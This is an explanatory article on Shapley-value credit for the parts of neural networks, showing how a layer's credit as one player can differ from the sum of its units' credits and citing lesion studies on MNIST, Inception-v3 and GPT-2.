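# How Shapley credit for the parts of a neural network depends on the choice of units

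## What does it mean to give Shapley credit to the parts of a network?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among the members of the group that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, and economists use it to divide profits and costs. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition (a set of players) that forms at random. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, applied the rule to networks by treating the parts of a network as the players and its performance as the thing to divide. Anyone who applies the rule this way must first decide what counts as one part, and the options range from single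 neurons to whole layers.

### A lesion experiment as a game

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units, usually arranged in layers, and is trained to perform a task by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. To find out which parts the task depends on, researchers switch parts off and measure how well the rest of the network performs. Switching a part off is called a *lesion*, a term from brain research. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) lesion a neuron by setting its output to zero. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) lesion filters, the pattern detectors of an image network. They fix a filter's output at its average over a set of validation images, because a zero would shift the average signal passed on from that layer. They do not retrain the network after a lesion, since retraining for every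 combination of lesions would take too much computation. The two kinds of lesion can leave the same network with different performance, so a part's credit depends on both the network and the way it is lesioned.

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, observe that a set of such experiments has the same form as a cooperative game. A *player* is a part that the experimenter either leaves intact or lesions as a whole. Let N be the set of all n players. For each subset S of N, the *worth* v(S) is the network's performance when only the players in S are intact. In a cooperative game the empty set must have worth 0, but a classifier that chooses among ten digits may still be right one time in ten with every part lesioned, so we subtract the performance with every part lesioned from every measurement. This doesn't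 change any player's credit, because credits depend only on differences between worths.

The *marginal contribution* of player i to a set S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in performance when the experimenter restores i while only the players in S are intact. A player has one marginal contribution for each set of other players, and these can be very different.

### What single lesions miss

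The score that takes the least compute uses only one of these marginal contributions. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores an attention head (one of the parallel sub-units in each layer of a language model) by zeroing the head's output and measuring the fall in accuracy on a task. In the notation above, this is v(N) − v(N without i), the head's marginal contribution when added to all the other parts.

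Two small networks show where this score goes wrong. Each has units a1 and a2 in layer A and unit b in layer B, and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The *either-unit network* works if b and at least one of a1 and a2 are intact. The *both-units network* works only if all three units are intact.

In the either-unit network, lesioning a1 or a2 alone changes nothing, because the other unit does the same job, while lesioning b lowers performance by 1. The network fails without layer A, so the zero scores for a1 and a2 would be misleading as a measure of the layer's importance. In the both-units network, every single lesion lowers performance by 1, so the three scores add up to 3, although the whole network's performance is only 1. Single lesions undercount parts that duplicate one another and count the same success several times when parts depend on one another.

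Both patterns occur in language models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the paths inside such models as combinations of logic gates, including OR gates, which need only one of several inputs, and AND gates, which need every input. They found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that are all necessary.

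Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure a case of backup in GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to somebody and the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and the intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 2.57 in its raw output scores. Lesioning all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Lesioning the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup that is perfectly dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, output derivative and single-lesion effect as a part that does nothing, so no score based only on those measurements can tell the two apart.

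Biologists ran into this problem earlier. Kaufman and colleagues note that knocking out one gene often has little visible effect, because the organism may have duplicates or alternative pathways. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov, Segev and colleagues (2003) studied simulated agents with evolved neural controllers. A method fitted to multi-lesion data predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than the classical single-lesion approach did.

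### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value uses all of a part's marginal contributions. Start with every part lesioned and restore the parts one at a time in some order. Each restoration changes the performance by some amount, possibly zero, possibly negative. The *Shapley credit* of a part is the change that its own restoration brings, averaged over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

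The sum runs over the n! orders of the players, and P is the set of players that come before i in each order. Three units have six possible orders. In both example networks, exactly one restoration in each order raises the worth from 0 to 1, so we only need to record which unit was restored at that step.

| Order of restoration | Either-unit network starts to work with | Both-units network starts to work with |
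|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b | b | b |
| a2, a1, b | b | b |
| a1, b, a2 | b | a2 |
| a2, b, a1 | b | a1 |
| b, a1, a2 | a1 | a2 |
| b, a2, a1 | a2 | a1 |

In the either-unit network, b makes the difference in four of the six orders, and a1 and a2 each do in one, so the credits are a1 = a2 = 1/6 and b = 2/3. The duplicates a1 and a2 get some credit, whereas their single-lesion scores were zero. In the both-units network, each unit completes the set in two of the six orders, so all three credits are 1/3.

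Ghorbani and Zou write the same quantity as an average over subsets, which shows how it relates to single lesions. For each set size from 0 to n − 1, they take the mean marginal contribution of i to sets of that size, and then they average these n means. For a1 in the either-unit network the means are 0, 1/2 and 0, and their average is 1/6. The last mean is the single-lesion score, because the only set of size n − 1 is everything except i. This score has a weight of 1/n in the credit, and for a1 it is 0.

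The usual argument for this particular average is that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms. In terms of network parts:

- Efficiency: the credits of all the parts add up to the worth of the intact network.
- Symmetry: two parts have equal credit if restoring one always has the same effect as restoring the other, whichever of the remaining parts are intact.
- Null player: a part has zero credit if restoring it never changes the performance, as with a neuron whose weights are all zero.
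- Additivity: when a performance measure is the sum of two others, a part's credit on the sum is the sum of its credits on the two.

Additivity is useful when test data can't be shared. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but may not share their test data. Each hospital can compute the credits on its own patients, and adding these gives the credits for the combined measure. Shapley's original list of axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces in *Shapley value*, had only three because his version of efficiency already covered the null player. It required the credits within a set T to add up to v(T) whenever the players outside T never change the value of any set they join.

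*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms single out the Shapley value for one trained network without having to apply to every conceivable game. It is enough to apply them to the network's own game, its subgames (here, the same network with some parts permanently off) and the sums and differences of these. But the axioms take the list of players as given, and none of them relates the credits under one list to the credits under another.

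Exact computation soon becomes impossible as the number of players grows. Ten players can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and each additional player doubles the number of lesion patterns. Ghorbani and Zou, like Dixit and colleagues, therefore average over a random sample of orders. Kaufman and colleagues had too few experiments even for that, so they trained a statistical predictor to estimate the missing results.

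### Dividends

An equivalent way to reach the same credits splits the worth into pieces before dividing it. The *dividend* d(T) of a set of players is the part of the worth that appears only when all members of T are intact. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, states the definition, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, as a recursion: the empty set has dividend 0, and for every other set

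d(T) = v(T) − the sum of d(R) over all proper subsets R of T.

One works upwards from single players, each time subtracting what the smaller sets already account for. The dividends of all subsets of S then add up to v(S), and the Shapley credit of a player is

φ(i) = the sum of d(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i,

where |T| is the number of players in T. Each dividend goes in equal shares to the players whose joint presence produces it.

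In the either-unit network, no unit achieves anything alone, and neither does the pair {a1, a2}, so their dividends are all 0. The pairs {a1, b} and {a2, b} each work, so each has d = 1. With all three units intact the worth is still 1, but the dividends of the two pairs add up to 2, so d({a1, a2, b}) = 1 − 2 = −1. This negative dividend corrects for double counting, since the network works with b and just one of a1 and a2. The credit of a1 is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and that of b is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as in the table. In the both-units network, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for all three units together, and each unit gets a third of it.

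Gong and colleagues apply the same decomposition to the damage that results from removing a set of heads. In the either-unit network, removing a1 or a2 alone does no damage, but removing both does damage of 1. The pair therefore has an interaction of +1, although its dividend in the lesion game is 0. The sign of a term in one account may therefore not hold in the other.

Kaufman and colleagues analysed yeast experiments in which the players were five genes that help repair DNA and the performance was survival after ultraviolet radiation. They had data for 21 of the 32 possible knockout patterns and predicted the rest. After they discarded the small dividends, six remained, all of which include the gene RAD18: 0.26 with REV3, 0.17 with RAD24, 0.12 with ELG1, 0.20 with REV3 and RAD24, 0.15 with REV3 and ELG1, and 0.10 with RAD24 and ELG1. Splitting each dividend equally among its genes gives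 RAD18 a credit of about 0.43, REV3 0.25, RAD24 0.19 and ELG1 0.14. The fifth gene, CTF18, is in none of the six, but it has a credit of 4% in the full analysis, where many tiny dividends add up.

Dividends contain more information than credits. Suppose three units each raise performance by a third, whatever the others do. Their credits are 1/3 each, as in the both-units network, although this network degrades gradually and the both-units network fails at the first lesion. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, where the neurons' individual contributions don't show whether two neurons overlap or depend on each other.

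### Grain, merged games and two credits for one layer

Shapley credit requires a list of players, and the level at which someone divides the network into players is called the *grain*. In the examples so far the grain was the single unit, but it could also have been the layer. Sometimes the experiment determines the grain. Kaufman and colleagues also reanalysed an older study of the worm *C. elegans*, in which a laser destroyed both neurons of a pair or neither. The players were therefore the eight pairs, which gave 256 lesion patterns instead of the 65,536 that sixteen separate neurons would have given. In an artificial network any part can be lesioned, so the analyst has to choose the grain. Dixit and colleagues score single neurons in one network and large blocks of neurons, called experts, in another.

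Moving to a coarser grain produces a new game, the *merged game*, in which each group of old players acts as one player. Besner follows Lehrer's 1988 definition, in which a set without the merged player keeps its old worth. A set with the merged player has the worth it had in the old game with all the group's members in that player's place. Kaufman and colleagues merge two elements at a time in the same way and call the result a compound element. If layer A becomes one player in the example networks, the players are A and b, and there are four sets to measure instead of eight. The network's weights and behaviour don't change, but the new game leaves out every experiment in which one unit of layer A is intact and the other is off.

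A layer, or any other group, can have credit in two ways. Its *group credit* is the Shapley credit it gets as a single player in the merged game. Its *summed credit* is the total of the Shapley credits its members get when they play separately. The summed credit of layer A is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 in the either-unit network and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 in the both-units network. Both quantities are meant to measure how much of the network's performance is due to the layer, and both use the same lesions and formula, which raises the question of whether they must agree.

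## Why can a group's Shapley credit differ from the sum of its members' credits?

A layer's credit as a single player can differ from the sum of its units' credits, and it does in both example networks. When layer A is a single player, its units are always on or off together. The two networks behave differently only when one unit of A is on and the other is off, so merging gives both the same game, in which performance is 1 if A and b are both intact and 0 otherwise. A and b have the same effect in this game, so each gets 1/2. The summed credit of A's units was 1/3 in the either-unit network and 2/3 in the both-units network, so merging raises the layer's credit by 1/6 in the first and lowers it by 1/6 in the second. Both calculations are exact, so better sampling would not close the gap.

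The gap between layer A's group credit and the summed credit of its units grows with the number of units. Suppose layer A has n units instead of two, and layer B still has only b. If the network needs b and at least one unit of A to work, a unit of A makes the difference only when b is restored first. Since b is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, this happens in a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the orders, which is A's summed credit. If the network instead needs b and all n units of A, the last unit restored makes the difference. That unit belongs to A in a fraction n/(n + 1) of the orders, which is then A's summed credit. In both cases, the merged game has two players, A and b, and the network needs both, so A's group credit is 1/2 for every n.

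| Units in layer A | Summed credit of A if any one unit suffices | Summed credit of A if all units are necessary | Group credit of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The network can't work without layer A, which has 100 interchangeable units. The units together get about 1% of the credit when an analyst scores them individually, but the layer gets 50% when the analyst scores whole layers.

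Most layers will lie between these extremes. If b and at least r of A's n units must be intact, b makes the difference whenever r or more of A's units precede it, and otherwise the r-th unit of A does. The number of A's units that precede b is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n, so the credits of A's units sum to r/(n + 1). This sum increases linearly with r and passes 1/2 at r = (n + 1)/2.

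### Harsanyi's paradox and the "right to talk"

Economists encountered the both-units case as a puzzle about bargaining. Suppose three people can divide a sum of money only if all three agree. If they bargain on equal terms, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one, there are two equal parties, so the pair gets half instead of two thirds. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, trace this joint-bargaining paradox to a 1977 book by Harsanyi, who found it in the Nash bargaining solution, another rule for dividing gains. According to Besner, Harsanyi also noted that in simple bargaining the paradox holds for every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, so it doesn't depend on the details of the Shapley formula.

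Chae and Heidhues (2004) explained the paradox by saying that players who merge give up several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this right as the right to make a proposal. In his earlier bargaining model, the members of each coalition first agree on a proposal, and a random draw then decides which coalition's proposal goes to the others. Every coalition has the same chance in the draw, whatever its size. A merged pair facing one outsider therefore makes the proposal half the time, whereas one of the two would make it two-thirds of the time if they stayed separate. Vidal-Puga changed the draw so that a coalition's chance is proportional to its size, and in the example he analysed, merging then benefited the players where it had not before.

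In a lesion experiment, a place in the order of restoration plays a part similar to a chance to talk. In the both-units network, the last unit to return makes the difference. Layer A has two chances in three of including that unit when a1 and a2 play separately, and one in two when they play as one. Losing a place explains why A's credit falls in this network, but not why it rises in the either-unit network, where A also gives up a place. In that network, a unit of A can make the difference only if b returned earlier. If a1 and a2 play separately, b has to come before both of them, which happens in a third of the orders. If they play as one, b has to come before a single player, which happens in half.

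Vidal-Puga's repair also has a drawback, because a group can gain credit by adding a member who contributes nothing. Suppose two players produce 1 only together, and a third never contributes anything. If the third player forms a group with player 2, the new rule gives 4/12 to player 1, 7/12 to player 2 and 1/12 to player 3. The pair gets 8/12, whereas player 2 alone would have had 1/2. Vidal-Puga defends this for human bargainers, since someone who must consult a spouse may be harder to persuade. In a network, the rule would allow a layer's credit to grow with the number of dead neurons in it, which few people would want from a measure of contribution.

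### The exact difference

The dividends give the size and sign of the difference for any network and any group. Let G be the only group that merges, and let T be a set with k ≥ 1 members inside G and m outside it. If every part plays separately, the k + m players in T share the dividend d(T) equally, so the members of G together get k/(k + m) of it.

In the merged game, the worth of a set is still a sum of old dividends. The dividend d(T) enters as soon as the merged player and the m outsiders of T are all intact. So it now belongs to a set of m + 1 players, and the merged player gets 1/(m + 1) of it. (Several old sets can end up as the same new set, for example {a1, b} and {a2, b}. Their dividends then add up, and the shares add up with them.) Subtracting one share from the other gives

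1/(m + 1) − k/(m + k) = −m(k − 1) / ((m + 1)(m + k)),

and hence, summing over all sets T that contain a member of G,

group credit − summed credit = the sum of −d(T) × m(k − 1) / ((m + 1)(m + k)).

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives the same two shares. If the set has t members and q of them are in the group, the summed credit is q/t and the group credit is 1/(t − q + 1).

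In the either-unit network, the pairs {a1, b} and {a2, b} each have only one member in layer A, so k − 1 = 0 and their terms are zero. The set of all three units has k = 2, m = 1 and a dividend of −1, so its term is +1/6. In the both-units network, the same set has a dividend of +1, so its term is −1/6. These terms match the differences found by counting orders.

| Members of G in T (k) | Outsiders in T (m) | Share of d(T) in the summed credit | Share of d(T) in the group credit | Difference |
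|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | 1/(m + 1) | 1/(m + 1) | 0 |
| any number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 1/2 | −9/22 |

A set affects the difference only if it contains at least two members of the group and at least one outsider, so it must have at least three players. Kępczyński and Skibski give a class of games in which the players are the nodes of a graph with weighted edges, and the worth of a set of nodes is the total weight of the edges among them. Only pairs have nonzero dividends in these games, so every group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits. An analyst who measures the dividends of single parts and pairs, and assumes the rest are zero, will therefore predict that merging never changes a group's credit.

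The yeast data of Kaufman and colleagues show how large the difference can be in measured dividends. Suppose that REV3, RAD24 and ELG1 merge into one player and RAD18 stays separate. Kaufman and colleagues kept six dividends, and the three that belong to pairs don't affect the difference. The three that belong to triples (0.20, 0.15 and 0.10) each involve RAD18 and two genes from the group, so the group loses a sixth of their total, or 0.075. Its credit falls from about 0.58 to 0.50, and RAD18's rises from about 0.43 to 0.50.

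The usual axioms don't determine which of the two credits is correct. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) extends several of them to groups. Three of its conditions hold for both credits: a group's credit is linear in the worth, it doesn't change when a null player joins the group, and one player's effect on what a second adds to a group equals the second's effect on what the first adds. These conditions leave open only the credit of a group of c players in a game where all n players are necessary. Setting it to 1/(n − c + 1) makes the group credit the only rule that fits, and setting it to c/n makes the summed credit the only one.

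Flores and colleagues defend the first stipulation with the example of a vote that must be unanimous, in which every party has the same power however many seats it holds. This argument is good if the group really acts as one, as a party does when all its members vote together. The members of a layer act as one in a lesion experiment only because the experimenter chose to switch them on or off together.

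### What decides the sign

By the identity, merging lowers a group's credit through every positive dividend that two or more members share with outsiders, and raises it through every negative one. As a rule of thumb, credit falls where members and outsiders are all necessary together, and rises where members can replace one another in combination with outsiders. Derks and Tijs (2000), in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, looked for games in which players can merge without loss and found two classes of them in telecommunication problems. Flores and colleagues quote a sufficient condition from their work: a group does not lose by merging if every set with a positive dividend either lies inside the group or contains at most one of its members. This follows from the identity, because any other set has a dividend of zero or less and so cannot lower the group's credit when it merges.

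This difference depends on how units outside the group change the relation between its members. Knowing whether the members are a team or duplicates is not enough to tell whether grouping them lowers or raises their credit. For example, suppose a network's only parts are a1 and a2, which form one layer, and it works if either is intact. The two units are perfect duplicates, but the layer's credit is 1 whether we treat it as one unit or add up its members' credits, because there are no outside units.

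The credit of a pair of players, i and j, can differ from the sum of their separate credits because merging them changes when their interaction is counted. Their *interaction*, for a given set of intact outsiders, is the effect of restoring both minus the effects of restoring each alone. It is positive if they help each other and negative if they duplicate each other. Suppose each player is restored at a random moment between 0 and 1. If i and j play separately, each one's own effect is counted at its own moment, and the interaction is counted at the later of the two. If they merge, both effects and the interaction are counted at one random moment. Their own effects average the same in both cases, so the group credit minus the summed credit is the average interaction at a single random moment minus the average interaction at the later of two. A single moment is on average halfway through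 the process, and the later of two is on average two thirds of the way through, when more outsiders are intact. Merging therefore raises the pair's credit if their interaction declines as outsiders return, and lowers it if the interaction grows.

Segal (2003) proved a condition of this kind for the Shapley value and for other rules based on random orders. The condition uses a *third difference*, the change an outsider makes to the interaction of two players. Merging is profitable if no outsider ever increases the interaction, whichever other outsiders are intact, and unprofitable if no outsider ever decreases it. If some third differences are positive and others negative, the condition doesn't apply, and one has to compute the sum in the identity.

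Knudsen and Østerdal give two small games in which merging players changes their combined credit in opposite directions. In the first, a set of one, two, three or four players is worth 1, 3, 6 or 9. The four players are alike, so each has a credit of 9/4 and any two have a summed credit of 9/2. If players 3 and 4 merge, their group credit is 14/3, which is slightly higher. The dividends are 1 for every single player, 1 for every pair, 0 for every triple and −1 for all four. The triples that contain both merging players therefore have no effect, and only the set of all four changes the pair's credit. With k = 2 and m = 2, its term is +1/6, and 9/2 + 1/6 = 14/3.

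Their other game has three players. A set with fewer than three members is worth the number of its members, and all three together are worth a, where a is more than 3. The credits of two players sum to 2a/3, but their credit as a group is (a + 1)/2. Only the dividend of all three players, a − 3, contributes to the difference. With k = 2 and m = 1, its term is −(a − 3)/6, which equals the group credit minus the summed credit. If a is 6, for example, merging lowers the pair's credit from 4 to 3.5.

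Both games are *convex*, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never shrinks when more of the others are present, so neither involves duplication. The signs differ because outsiders change the interaction between two players in opposite directions. In the four-player game, the interaction falls from 1 when at most one outsider is intact to 0 when both are. In the three-player game, it grows from 0 without the third player to a − 3 with that player. Knudsen and Østerdal conclude that even in convex games, players who receive their Shapley values can sometimes gain by merging and sometimes by splitting up.

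In an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, which Vidal-Puga analyses, changing one number determines whether a pair's credit is more or less than the sum of its members' credits. Players 1 and 2 are each worth 1 alone, and player 3 is worth 43/16. Player 3 together with either of the others is worth 31/8, and all three are worth 83/16. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 5/2 if they have full information, but only 2 if they don't, because they can't trust each other's reports. Merging them raises their total credit from 78/32 to 80/32 with full information, but lowers it from 218/96 to 216/96 without it. The interaction of players 1 and 2 is 1/8 in both cases when player 3 is present. When player 3 is absent, it is 1/2 with full information and 0 without it. Similarly, two layers whose units work in the same way with the rest of a network can have differences of opposite signs, because their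 units work differently when the rest is off.

The identity holds for any group, including one that cuts across layers. Suppose b merges with a1 in the either-unit network. The merged player produces the full output by itself, so its credit is 1, up from a total of 5/6 for b and a1 separately. The credit of a2, which was a backup, falls from 1/6 to 0. In the both-units network, the same merger lowers the pair's credit from 2/3 to 1/2. Flores and colleagues describe a similar case from Segal, in which workers can produce nothing without a certain firm. Merging the firm with one worker is profitable if that worker is a substitute for the others, and unprofitable if the worker complements them.

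Two players can also act together in ways other than merging. Haller studied two such agreements in 1994, and both translate into lesion experiments. In a proxy agreement, one player acts for both and the other becomes a null player, as if one switch controlled both units and the other did nothing. Besner points out that for the Shapley value this is equivalent to a merger, because removing a null player doesn't change the credits of the others. In an association agreement, each member contributes as if all the members had joined, so both units are intact as long as either switch is on. If a1 and a2 form an association in the both-units network, the lesion game becomes that of the either-unit network, and their total credit is 1/3, compared with 2/3 when they act separately and 1/2 when they merge. An analyst who treats some parts as a unit therefore also has to specify how the unit responds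 when only some of its switches are on.

Haller also considered other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other players the same weight. Knudsen and Østerdal report that he found conditions under which proxy agreements always benefit the players who make them, or never do, and that the Shapley value doesn't meet these conditions. This fits with the examples above, in which the sign of the difference depends on the game.

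### Credit that moves to or from other parts

Efficiency also holds in the merged game, so whatever a group gains or loses by merging, the unmerged players lose or gain in total. When layer A merges, the credit of unit b falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in the either-unit network and rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in the both-units network, although b is still a separate unit and is lesioned in the same way. The change for each outsider in T is +d(T)(k − 1)/((m + 1)(m + k)), and the sum over the m outsiders cancels the group's own change. McQuillin and Sugden call such effects merge-externalities. They show that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies a condition on these effects together with efficiency and equal gains in two-player games.

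These shifts can also change the ranking of parts. Flores and colleagues use a social network of nine people. Persons 4 and 6 each have three contacts of their own, and person 5 links the two of them. A set is worth 1 if it has at least two people and all of them are connected through members of the set, and 0 otherwise. Persons 4 and 6 have the highest individual credits, 139/360 each, and person 5 has 130/360. The pair {4, 6} has the highest summed credit, 0.77, ahead of {4, 5} with 0.75. But {4, 5} has a group credit of 0.67, while {4, 6} has only 0.50. This is because persons 4 and 6 can't connect without person 5 and always can with person 5, so the merged game is the same two-player game as in the example networks.

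The same thing happens with data from a real network. Flores and colleagues used random sampling to estimate credits for the people behind the Bali bombing, with a worth that depends on their known contacts. Samudra had the highest individual credit, 0.358, while Feri was third with 0.032 and Azahari was fourth with 0.012. Samudra and Feri have a group credit of 0.350, less than the 0.390 sum of their individual credits, while Samudra and Azahari have a group credit of 0.392, more than their sum of 0.370. The pair with Azahari has the second-highest group credit of all pairs, and the pair with Feri is fifteenth. Flores and colleagues explain this by noting that Samudra already has all of Feri's contacts. Someone who picks parts of a neural network by their individual credits and then switches them off together may therefore pick the wrong set.

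### All groups at once

An analyst who scores layers instead of neurons usually merges every layer, not just one. The derivation is the same, except that the outsiders of T now merge as well. Let q(T) be the number of groups that have at least one member in T. In the merged game the dividend d(T) belongs to these q(T) groups, and each gets an equal share, so

group credit of G = the sum of d(T)/q(T) over all sets T with a member in G.

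Summing the credits of G's members gives G k/|T| of the same dividend, where k is the number of its members in T. If the dividend is positive, treating a group as a single unit lowers its credit when it has more members in T than the average among groups with members in T, and raises its credit when it has fewer. If the dividend is negative, the effects are reversed.

A group's Shapley credit can depend on whether other groups are merged too. Suppose a network has two layers of two units each, and all four units are necessary. If the units are scored separately, each gets 1/4, so each layer's units sum to 1/2. If only layer A is merged, there are three players, all necessary, and A gets 1/3. If both layers are merged, each gets 1/2 again. Layer A loses credit in the second case because it is scored at a coarser grain than layer B. A published difference between two grains is therefore hard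 to interpret without knowing how the rest of the network was grouped.

If the layers have different sizes, the difference remains even when every layer is merged into one unit. Let layer A have 10 units and layer B have 30. If all 40 units are necessary, the last one restored belongs to B three times in four, so the summed credits are 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. If one intact unit in each layer is enough, the network starts to work when the second layer gets its first unit back. That second layer is A whenever the first unit restored belongs to B, so the summed credits are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. The group credits are 1/2 each in both cases. Summed credit is therefore higher than group credit for large layers whose units are all necessary and for small layers whose units duplicate one another. Chen and colleagues found both OR gates and AND gates in language models, so we can't predict the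 direction of the difference from layer sizes alone.

### When the two credits agree

The terms of the identity vanish when k is 1 or m is 0. If no two members of the group interact, no set with a nonzero dividend contains two of them. Besner calls two players *disjointly productive* if the presence of one never changes the marginal contribution of the other, and shows that this holds exactly when every set that contains both has a dividend of 0. If every two members of a group are disjointly productive, the group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits, and every outsider keeps its old credit. Besner suggests using this to save computing time, since an analyst who knows that certain parts don't influence one another can merge them and calculate the credits of the others from a smaller game.

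Besner also argues that, for fairness, someone who takes part in an online project through several user accounts should get the same total as someone who does the same work through one account. A person creates no extra gain by cooperating with himself, so the accounts are disjointly productive, and the Shapley value gives the same total in both cases. Neurons in one layer are rarely disjointly productive, because later layers combine their outputs.

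When m = 0, the group does not interact with the rest of the network. The amount that restoring the group, or any part of it, adds to performance then doesn't depend on which units outside the group are intact. The members may still interact with one another. Besner calls such a group a dummy coalition and shows that its members' Shapley credits add up to the worth of the group alone, v(G). The group credit is also v(G), because the merged player always contributes that amount.

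The two credits can also agree because positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose layer A has three units, and the network works if b and at least two of them are intact. By the formula r/(n + 1), the summed credit of A is 2/4, the same as its group credit. Each of the three sets made up of b and two units of A has a dividend of 1 and a term of −1/6, and the set of all four units has a dividend of −2 and a term of +1/2. The agreement disappears if the layer gains one more unit.

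Cancellation can also hide changes in the credit of other units. Suppose that a network does two tasks and its performance is the number of tasks it can do. One task requires a1, a2 and b, and the other requires c and either a1 or a2. By additivity, the credits of a1 and a2 sum to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and layer A as a single unit also gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But merging A raises b's credit from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers c's from 2/3 to 1/2. Comparing only A's two credits would miss that c has twice b's credit at the finer grain and the same credit at the coarser one.

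The two credits can agree and still describe the group poorly. In an example by Kępczyński and Skibski, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other cooperation takes place. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} each have a credit of 1, whether the pair is treated as one player or its members' credits are added. But if A and B leave, one unit is lost, and if A and C leave, both are. To capture this difference, Kępczyński and Skibski remove the members of a group one at a time, recompute the Shapley credits after each removal, and add up the credit each member had just before it was removed. This total, which they call the Union Shapley value, doesn't depend on the order of removal. It gives the group one player's share of the dividend of every coalition that contains at least one of its members, so {A, B} gets 1/2 and {A, C} gets 1.

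The Union Shapley value is useful for finding which parts to remove for the greatest damage, but it doesn't divide performance among the parts. All four players together get a value of 1, although they produce two units.

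## Which parts of real networks have been treated as players?

Researchers have to lesion a trained network in many combinations to find the dividends that make a group's credit differ from the sum of its members' credits. This takes a lot of computation, so most of them use only one size of unit. Their players range from a third of an attention head to a whole layer of a language model. The studies also differ in the lesion, performance measure and sampling they use.

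### Brain tissue, neurons and filters

Researchers first applied the method to nervous systems, where the instruments largely determine what the players are. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis* and demonstrated it on a neurophysiological model and on data from reversible deactivation, which temporarily switches off a piece of nervous tissue. The paper also proposed the method for transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs a patch of cortex from outside the skull. The player is then whatever tissue the pulse reaches, even if the brain doesn't use that tissue as one unit.

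Dixit and colleagues wrote a software package for this analysis and used it on artificial networks. Their smallest players are the neurons of a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They varied the hidden layer from 5 to 200 neurons and trained every version ten times each with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), a penalty on their squares (L2), and no penalty. In the 200-neuron networks, lesioning the 40 neurons with the highest credit reduced accuracy to chance level under both penalties, but only to 50% without one. Lesioning the other 160 did not harm the networks trained with a penalty and slightly harmed those trained without one.

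Only hidden neurons are players here, because the input and output layers always stay intact. No players lie outside the hidden layer, so its summed credit and group credit both equal the accuracy of the intact network minus the accuracy with every hidden neuron off. The choice of players still affects the neurons' credits. If b always stayed intact in the either-unit network, a1 and a2 would each get 1/2, instead of the 1/6 they get when b is a player too.

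Ghorbani and Zou put all 17,216 filters before the last layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier, into a single game, because scoring one layer at a time misses the interactions between layers. Their algorithm disables the filters one after another in a random order and stops measuring once performance falls below a set threshold. It also stops sampling a filter once it is clear whether that filter is among the 100 with the highest credit. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain random sampling, and the two sets of credits agreed closely (R² = 0.975).

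Switching off the ten filters with the highest credit cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and switching off the top twenty cut it to 8%. Switching off twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou then kept the same players and changed the performance measure to the success rate of adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that mislead the classifier) minus the accuracy on clean images. The rank correlation between the new credits and the old ones was only 0.3. A third measure was the smaller network's accuracy at classifying gender on a set of faces balanced by sex and race. Some filters had negative credit on this measure, and switching off the most harmful ones raised the average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

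Ghorbani and Zou also counted how many of the 100 most important filters of Inception-v3 lie in each layer, and found more of them in the early layers. These counts don't measure a layer's credit, because a layer whose filters can replace one another may be indispensable and still have no filter among the top 100.

### Inside and among attention heads

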